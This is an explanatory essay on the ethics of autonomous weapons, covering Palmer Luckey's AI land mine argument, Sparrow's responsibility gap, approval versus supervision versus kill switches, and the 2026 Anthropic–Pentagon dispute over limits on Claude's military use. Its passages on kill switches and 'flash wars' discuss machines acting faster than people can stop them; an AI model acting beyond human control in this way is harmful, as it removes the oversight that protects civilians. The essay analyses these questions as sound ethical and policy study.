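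The naval systems are better precedents, but only for a narrow use. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had automated air and missile defenses since at least the 1980s, for attacks too fast for people to answer. A person switches on the automatic mode, and the main targets are incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Few civilians are likely to be in the way of a missile about to hit a warship, so these systems have a much easier task than a weapon that looks for trucks in a city. Even so, Scharre said, armies have seldom used the automatic modes in conflicts, and there were friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defense system in 2003.

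The best reply to the argument from precedent is that autonomous weapons are less predictable. Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon partly by the uncertainty that remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. He uses this to distinguish it from automatic systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships. Leveringhaus likewise concludes that autonomous weapons are a problem at present because they are not predictable enough. A soldier who lays a pressure mine knows what will set it off, but one who lays a mine with a neural network may know only its average error rate, not which bus it will mistake for a tank. The pressure mine is no safer in this case, though, because it will explode under the bus too. Predictability helps only if the soldier can use it, for instance by keeping buses off the road.

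Luckey is also wrong that countries can't give up a weapon once it exists. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend killer robots in some circumstances but reject the argument that others will build them anyway. They point to the Mine Ban Treaty, in which many countries agreed not to use a weapon that already existed. Their example is less convincing now that five members have left the treaty because of Russia. It still shows that countries can give up a weapon for decades, although some may want it back when a neighbor invades another country.

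### Does a smarter arsenal prevent wars?

Luckey argues that autonomous weapons can prevent wars by deterring them. At TED he described a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, then a second version in which autonomous drones, submarines and aircraft stop the invasion. He said countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win, so making defeat obvious in advance keeps the peace. He wants to turn America's allies into "prickly porcupines that nobody wants to step on". If this works, it prevents far more civilian deaths than a better mine could.

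Scharre starts from a similar theory of war but is less sure of the result. He told Rodriguez that disagreement about the balance of power can cause war, and that AI may increase that disagreement. Governments can count each other's ships and tanks, but they can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting. Both sides may then expect to win, which on Luckey's own theory would make war more likely.

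There is also evidence of the opposite effect. Better satellites and intelligence let the United States see Russia preparing to invade Ukraine, and drones make it hard for either army there to gather troops for a surprise assault. Scharre concludes that the technology could have either effect, depending on how countries use it. He also worries about "flash wars", in which machines react to each other so fast that fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Armies have no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can use when prices move too quickly.

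Current Affairs' *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile profile in a left-wing magazine, makes two further objections. The first is that countries can blunder into a disastrous war, as they did in 1914 and nearly did in the Cuban missile crisis. The second is that Luckey assumes America will use its power defensively, although its record includes Vietnam and the strike on the Iranian school. This objection applies more to long-range American forces than to coastal defenses for Taiwan, which would be little use for invading anyone. Elke Schwarz, in Ethics & International Affairs' *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks people should ask whether their present choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law.

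The deterrence case also gives little support to the land mine argument. Ordinary mines deter invaders too, which is partly why Finland and Poland wanted to have them again. If deterrence were all that mattered, an army might prefer many cheap mines to a smaller number that could tell a bus from a tank.

### Arkin and Strawser

Philosophers and engineers had made more careful versions of Luckey's argument for years before he did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots may eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Sparrow summarizes Arkin's reasons: a robot can accept more danger while confirming a target, will have better sensors, feels no fear or anger, need not share human biases, and can combine information faster. Arkin would also give robots an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

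Arkin compares the robot with a human soldier, a much harder standard than Luckey's land mine, because a soldier, unlike a pressure plate, can recognize a bus. Software could therefore be a great improvement on an ordinary mine and still be worse than the soldier who might have guarded the road instead.

Sparrow replies that telling objects apart is only part of the task. Children sometimes climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and a weapon that correctly recognized the tank could kill them. A warship too badly damaged to fight may look the same on radar as one that is still dangerous. Judging how much civilian harm an attack would justify requires an understanding of the whole battle and of how the enemy will respond. Sparrow thought such judgments would need an AI with human-level general intelligence, and he doubted that a list of rules could replace them. Machine vision has improved greatly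 since he wrote, but recognizing the tank doesn't solve the playground case. He concedes that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. A road closed to civilians could be one such setting.

Simpson and Müller would permit killer robots only if civilians face a lower risk of being unjustly killed by an army that uses them alongside people than by an army of people alone. That risk must also be as low as technology can feasibly make it. They compare this to a dam that could burst but leaves the villagers below it safer than they were with natural floods.

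Luckey's argument deals with only half of this test. His AI mine may be less dangerous than an ordinary one, but it is not as safe as it could feasibly be if requiring a soldier's approval before it fires would cut the risk further and still stop the tanks. Simpson and Müller also use a different baseline from Luckey's, namely what a human army would otherwise do, and on a busy road that army might lay no mines.

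Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft in a just war. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that a commander who orders someone to do something good should not expose that person to needless danger, other things being equal. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him calling drones "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors farther from their enemies. That comparison resembles Luckey's argument from precedent.

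Strawser's principle supports removing the pilot from the aircraft, which is different from removing people from the decision. According to a summary of his paper on the blog The Other Side of History, he defends weapons with a human in or on the loop and rejects those without one. Others have stretched his argument further. IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut* (2016) describes his paper as being about a requirement to deploy "autonomous drones", and adds that failing to protect soldiers when the technology exists is itself an ethical decision. That is close to the "no moral high ground" argument Luckey made at Pepperdine eight years later. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses Strawser's principle to argue for autonomous weapons.

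Critics reply that protecting soldiers is not enough. Hall reports that Jai Galliott, who also co-wrote the MinAI proposal, objects that drone warfare violates proportionality. Simpson and Müller deny that an army may put civilians in more danger to protect its own soldiers. In any case, the principle gives no reason to prefer an AI mine to an ordinary one, since both let soldiers leave the road, so the case for the AI mine depends entirely on protecting the people in the bus.

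### Stephens and Boyle

In July 2026, Trae Stephens and the investor Katherine Boyle argued in The Washington Post that the United States should be first and fastest in building AI weapons. Stephens co-founded Anduril with Luckey and has the same commercial interest in that conclusion. Speed can matter morally, since a country that falls behind may lose a just war. But if an army fields a weapon before measuring how often it mistakes civilians for targets, the army can't know whether the weapon is the less harmful choice.

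Regan and Davidovic use just war theory to support the opposite emphasis. They argue that preparing justly for war includes rigorously testing an AI weapon's safety and reliability before a state deploys it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* cautions that reliability is not a simple measure. For example, a mine that works well in June may fail in snow. This complicates the arguments both for and against AI weapons.

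Thorough testing of a mine need not take long, though. To be 95 percent confident that it mistakes fewer than one in 100,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, testers would need to watch about 300,000 civilian vehicles pass without a false alarm. Ten test units without explosives, each beside a different road with 1,000 vehicles a day, would reach that number in a month. Repeating the test in each season would take about a year, which is a short delay for a weapon an army may keep for decades.

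## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

The commander who ordered the weapon's use should usually answer for the deaths, along with the state the commander serves. This is fair only if the commander knew roughly how often the weapon makes mistakes and could limit where and for how long it operated. A maker that hid the error rate, or an army that never measured it, deserves much of the blame. Some critics think even this is not enough, because a machine should never decide that a person dies.

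### What "taking responsibility" requires

At TED, Luckey proposed asking about each weapon whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force". He didn't explain what that involves. It could mean only that a general says afterwards that the decision was his. More strictly, it could mean that a particular person made the decision and knew enough to make it well, and that if it goes wrong, somebody will investigate what happened and compensate the victims.

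An officer who lays ordinary mines can meet the stricter standard by signing the order, keeping civilians off the road, recording each mine's position and making sure somebody clears them. With an AI mine, the officer would also have to know its false alarm rate on that kind of road. The mine would have to send its sensor data somewhere safe before it exploded, or investigators could not tell whether the software mistook a bus for a tank or the officer put the mine in the wrong place.

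Luckey told the TED audience that the world has had "systems that act out our will autonomously" for decades. If that describes AI weapons correctly, responsibility simply belongs to the people whose will the weapons carry out. The main philosophical objection is that an autonomous weapon may do something nobody willed.

### Sparrow's argument and the replies

Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this objection in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He then asks who could fairly answer for the deaths when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

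The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, and they can't predict everything that a system able to learn and choose will do. The commander ordered the attack, but an order to destroy tanks doesn't determine which vehicle the software will classify as a tank. The machine can't answer for the deaths either, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

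The commander is a better candidate for responsibility than this suggests. Suppose an army lays 100 AI mines for 20 days, 100 civilian vehicles pass each one daily, and tests show that the software mistakes one in 100,000 for a tank. That makes 200,000 passes and about two attacks on civilians. The commander can know that there will probably be about two attacks without knowing which vehicles the mines will hit. Someone who accepts that risk can fairly answer for it, as a factory owner can answer for a known rate of accidents.

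Without tests, the commander can't make this estimate. But using an untested weapon among civilians is reckless, and people can be blamed for recklessness even when they did not foresee the particular death.

Simpson and Müller, who defend killer robots in some circumstances, reply to Sparrow that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. They say the public has a responsibility to regulate the weapon's design. Under such rules, the maker would be at fault if the weapon made more mistakes than allowed, and the commander would be at fault for using it in unapproved conditions. If the rules were too lax, the government would be at fault. Some deaths might still be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm.

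Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when no individual is to blame, and may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. But victims often have no court that can make it pay. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, one of Luckey's precedents for autonomous weapons, but its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and its captain ordered the attack. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the government and several weapons makers. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. No court decided who was to blame, even though a person had approved the attack.

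American law also gives weapons makers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The disclosure condition matters for AI weapons because the maker may know the software's weaknesses better than anyone else, and it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for an error rate the maker kept secret.

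The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how small the responsibility gap that philosophers describe can be. Moffett writes that the drones were "completely beyond the control" of their operators. The three people who died, Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, were running for shelter. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided that it would attack gas cylinders and had chosen which gas station to send it toward.

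Both descriptions can be accurate. Perhaps nobody could stop the drone after launch, but the people who sent it to a gas station in a city can still be held responsible for that choice. The larger obstacle is that Russia is unlikely to prosecute them.

### The soldier who lays an ordinary mine

A soldier who lays an ordinary mine doesn't choose its victim either. If that alone created a responsibility gap, armies would have had one for as long as they have used mines. The usual answer is that the soldier is responsible because he knows what the mine will do. An officer who puts a pressure mine on a bus route can't claim he didn't foresee that it would explode under a bus.

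Sparrow, the philosopher best known for the responsibility gap, is not very concerned about anti-tank mines, which are close to the weapon in Luckey's example. He told Jacobin that a modern anti-tank mine "in a sense, chooses its target", since it is designed to tell a tractor from an enemy armored vehicle. Some of these mines count vehicles, so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first one explodes. "It is hard to get too worried about that", he said. He sees a greater problem at the other extreme, where something like a chatbot chooses targets.

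Ordinary mines have a different accountability gap, which in practice is often worse. A mine may kill somebody decades after the war, when the soldier who laid it is dead and the unit's records are lost. The explosion also destroys much of the evidence. An AI mine that recorded its position, its software version and what its sensors detected would leave investigators much more evidence. Luckey could fairly count this in favor of AI mines, although a simple position log would provide part of the benefit.

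An AI mine gives the officer who uses it a new excuse. If it kills children on a bus, the officer can say that the software should have recognized them, which no one could say of a pressure mine. The maker can blame the way the officer used the mine, and both can point to the official who approved it. An army could prevent this by naming one officer to answer for each minefield before anyone arms it and giving that officer the test results.

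### When a machine decides a death

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality. He thought a person should make any decision to use lethal force and should bear the moral weight of each death. Peter Asaro, who asked about Anduril's error rates, argued in 2012 that a killing is justified only if a human being has considered the reasons for it. He compared this to a trial, arguing that correct verdicts would not be reason enough for people to let a computer conduct one.

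Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, made a similar objection in the Washington Examiner in August 2026. He had helped write a longer version in a March court brief by 14 Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They argue that an act of war can be just only if a person judges whether the force is proportionate and whether it respects the immunity of noncombatants. Because they consider these judgments "prudential—not mere pattern matching", they conclude that no autonomous weapon could meet the conditions, however accurate it became.

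This argument appears to rule out ordinary mines as well. An officer may judge that a minefield is proportionate, but nobody judges the specific vehicle that sets off a mine. If the officer's general judgment is enough for an ordinary mine, it should be enough for an AI mine too. The theologians could reject both without contradiction, and they cite the American bishops' view that people must control "any weapon system". But Luckey's comparison does show that their position requires giving up ordinary mines as well as AI weapons.

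A common reply is that potential victims care more about being spared than about who or what decides. Suppose parents must choose which of two mined roads their children's bus will take. On one, a soldier approves each explosion and mistakenly kills the passengers of two buses in every 100,000. On the other, software decides and mistakenly kills the passengers of one bus in every 100,000. Most parents would probably choose the road with the software. Anyone who wants the law to require a soldier's approval would have to explain to them why a human decision is worth the extra deaths.

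The reply is strong, but it doesn't settle every case. Many people would refuse to let software sentence criminals to death even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do. They think somebody condemned to die is owed a decision by another person. This objection applies best to weapons that identify particular people and kill them on purpose. When a mine hits a school bus by mistake, nobody has decided that the children should die, and above all they were owed a weapon that didn't make the mistake.

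The Red Cross makes a similar distinction, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a blog post of 3 December 2026, renews the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The distinction is imperfect because tanks have crews, and software that decides to destroy a tank also decides that its crew may die.

Human decisions can also be poor. According to the Israeli officers who described Lavender, people often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. It is hard to see how such a brief check respected anyone's dignity. Soldiers in battle make terrible mistakes too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with a Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Ramos nevertheless argues for keeping human judgment. Whether he is right depends partly on the alternative, since an exhausted soldier can misidentify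 someone but can also have doubts and hold fire.

### Approval, supervision and the kill switch

Human control is useful only if the person has enough time and information to change what the weapon does. The three usual forms of control differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Form of control | If nobody responds | Time needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (human in the loop) | The weapon doesn't attack | Enough to examine each target before the attack | A clear view of the target and of who is nearby |
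| Supervision (human on the loop) | The attack goes ahead | Enough warning to notice a mistake and stop it | The same view, plus an alert that an attack is coming |
| Kill switch | The weapon carries on | Enough to discover a fault before it does more harm | A sign that the weapon is misbehaving |

A vehicle that comes into view 300 meters from a mine at 50 kilometers an hour arrives in about 22 seconds. If a soldier needs 10 seconds to examine it, there is time to require the soldier's approval before the mine explodes. Supervision, where the mine explodes unless the soldier stops it, could also work, but only if the mine alerts the soldier early enough. An alert five seconds before the explosion would let the soldier stop the attack but leave too little time to find out whether it is a mistake.

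Suppose that software wrongly identifies 100 buses as tanks. A soldier examines 90 of them in time and correctly rejects nine in ten of those, but is too busy to look at the other ten. If the mine needs approval to attack, nine buses are hit. If the soldier only supervises, the mine attacks unless the soldier stops it, so the ten unexamined buses are hit too, making 19. The number hit more than doubles although the soldier is just as accurate. However, a mine that needs approval would also let through any tanks that the soldier didn't examine. If an enemy jammed the link to the soldier, a mine that needs approval would hold its fire, while a supervised one would attack.

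A kill switch does less than either. Luckey says every Anduril product has one, and CBS News describes its purpose as letting people intervene in an emergency or stop "undesired behavior". To use it, the operator has to know that something is wrong, and often the first sign is that the weapon has attacked the wrong target. If one of 50 mines running the same software destroyed a school bus, turning off the other 49 within minutes might save many lives, but somebody would first have to report the explosion and trace it to the mine.

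Luckey's kill switch is a sensible safety feature, but it can't replace a decision about each target. It also does little to make the person holding it responsible for an attack. An operator who learns of the target only after the explosion can fairly be held responsible for leaving a faulty weapon switched on, but not for choosing to attack the bus.

### Luckey and Stephens

Luckey's co-founder Trae Stephens has described human control in stricter terms. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that Anduril's technology helps people make the right decisions, so that there is "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" whenever a decision could involve killing. TechCrunch reported this remark alongside Luckey's Pepperdine talk in October 2024. Luckey had mocked the slogan that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, but Stephens seemed to rule out such decisions by robots.

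Anduril denied that the two men disagreed. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that Stephens didn't mean a human should always make the call, only that somebody should be accountable. This explanation makes his remark compatible with Luckey's TED test, but also much weaker. Most listeners would take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each attack. On Anduril's reading, a commander who released a swarm in the morning could be accountable for everything it attacked that afternoon.

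Stephens and Luckey otherwise differ mostly in emphasis. Stephens presents the technology as a way to help people decide. Luckey went further on *Fox News Sunday*, where he put the quality of the weapon ahead of keeping robots out of the decision. Neither has said publicly how much time or information the accountable person must have.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who controls AI weapons led to a lawsuit in 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all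 lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess the military. The theologians supported Anthropic in court but pointed out that they object on principle, so better technology could resolve Anthropic's objection without resolving theirs.

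The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not limit what the military may lawfully do. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is what they meant, it was a serious problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

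The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. It also found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Anthropic's usage rules were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

The two sides disagreed about who should decide when the technology was ready, but they were closer on the weapons themselves than their public quarrel suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "involvement" is vague, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

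#### Luckey's argument for elected control

Luckey took the Pentagon's side. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that such decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", through the leaders they elect. He said a defense company that goes beyond the law in deciding whom to work with is asking for a "corporatocracy". He also applied this to Google, which left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested.

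In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he added that if every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to check each operation against a "patchwork" of company rules. He thought the chain of command, not a company, should be responsible for the use of force. But he also said that somebody could probably have obtained equivalent policies by negotiating more tactfully. Anthropic's rival OpenAI did reach a deal with the Pentagon and says its contract contains the same safeguards. If that is true, such limits alone don't prevent the Pentagon from working with a supplier.

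Luckey is right that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have a dangerous amount of power. Anthropic didn't have that power, though, and a company that refuses a sale doesn't control the army if the army can buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said there were many other vendors.

Elected control also meets only part of Luckey's own test, because it settles who should decide but not whether they know enough to decide well. The supplier has a duty here, since it may be the first to learn that its product is unreliable. The standard Luckey set on Fox was to use the best available technology and be as certain as possible. By that standard, a commander should want to hear a warning that Claude isn't ready to choose targets. But that warning has little bearing on Luckey's mine, because a language model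 is very different from a small program that recognizes vehicles.

#### The court cases

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Three days earlier, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was then treating the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

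Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon was already replacing Claude by then, as Vincent (2026) reported two weeks after the ruling in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

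On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the model "a fundamental black box". The same unpredictability was Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

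Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported on 21 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

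The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rehearing could change how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that sets limits, but it would not decide whether Claude or any other AI may choose whom to kill.
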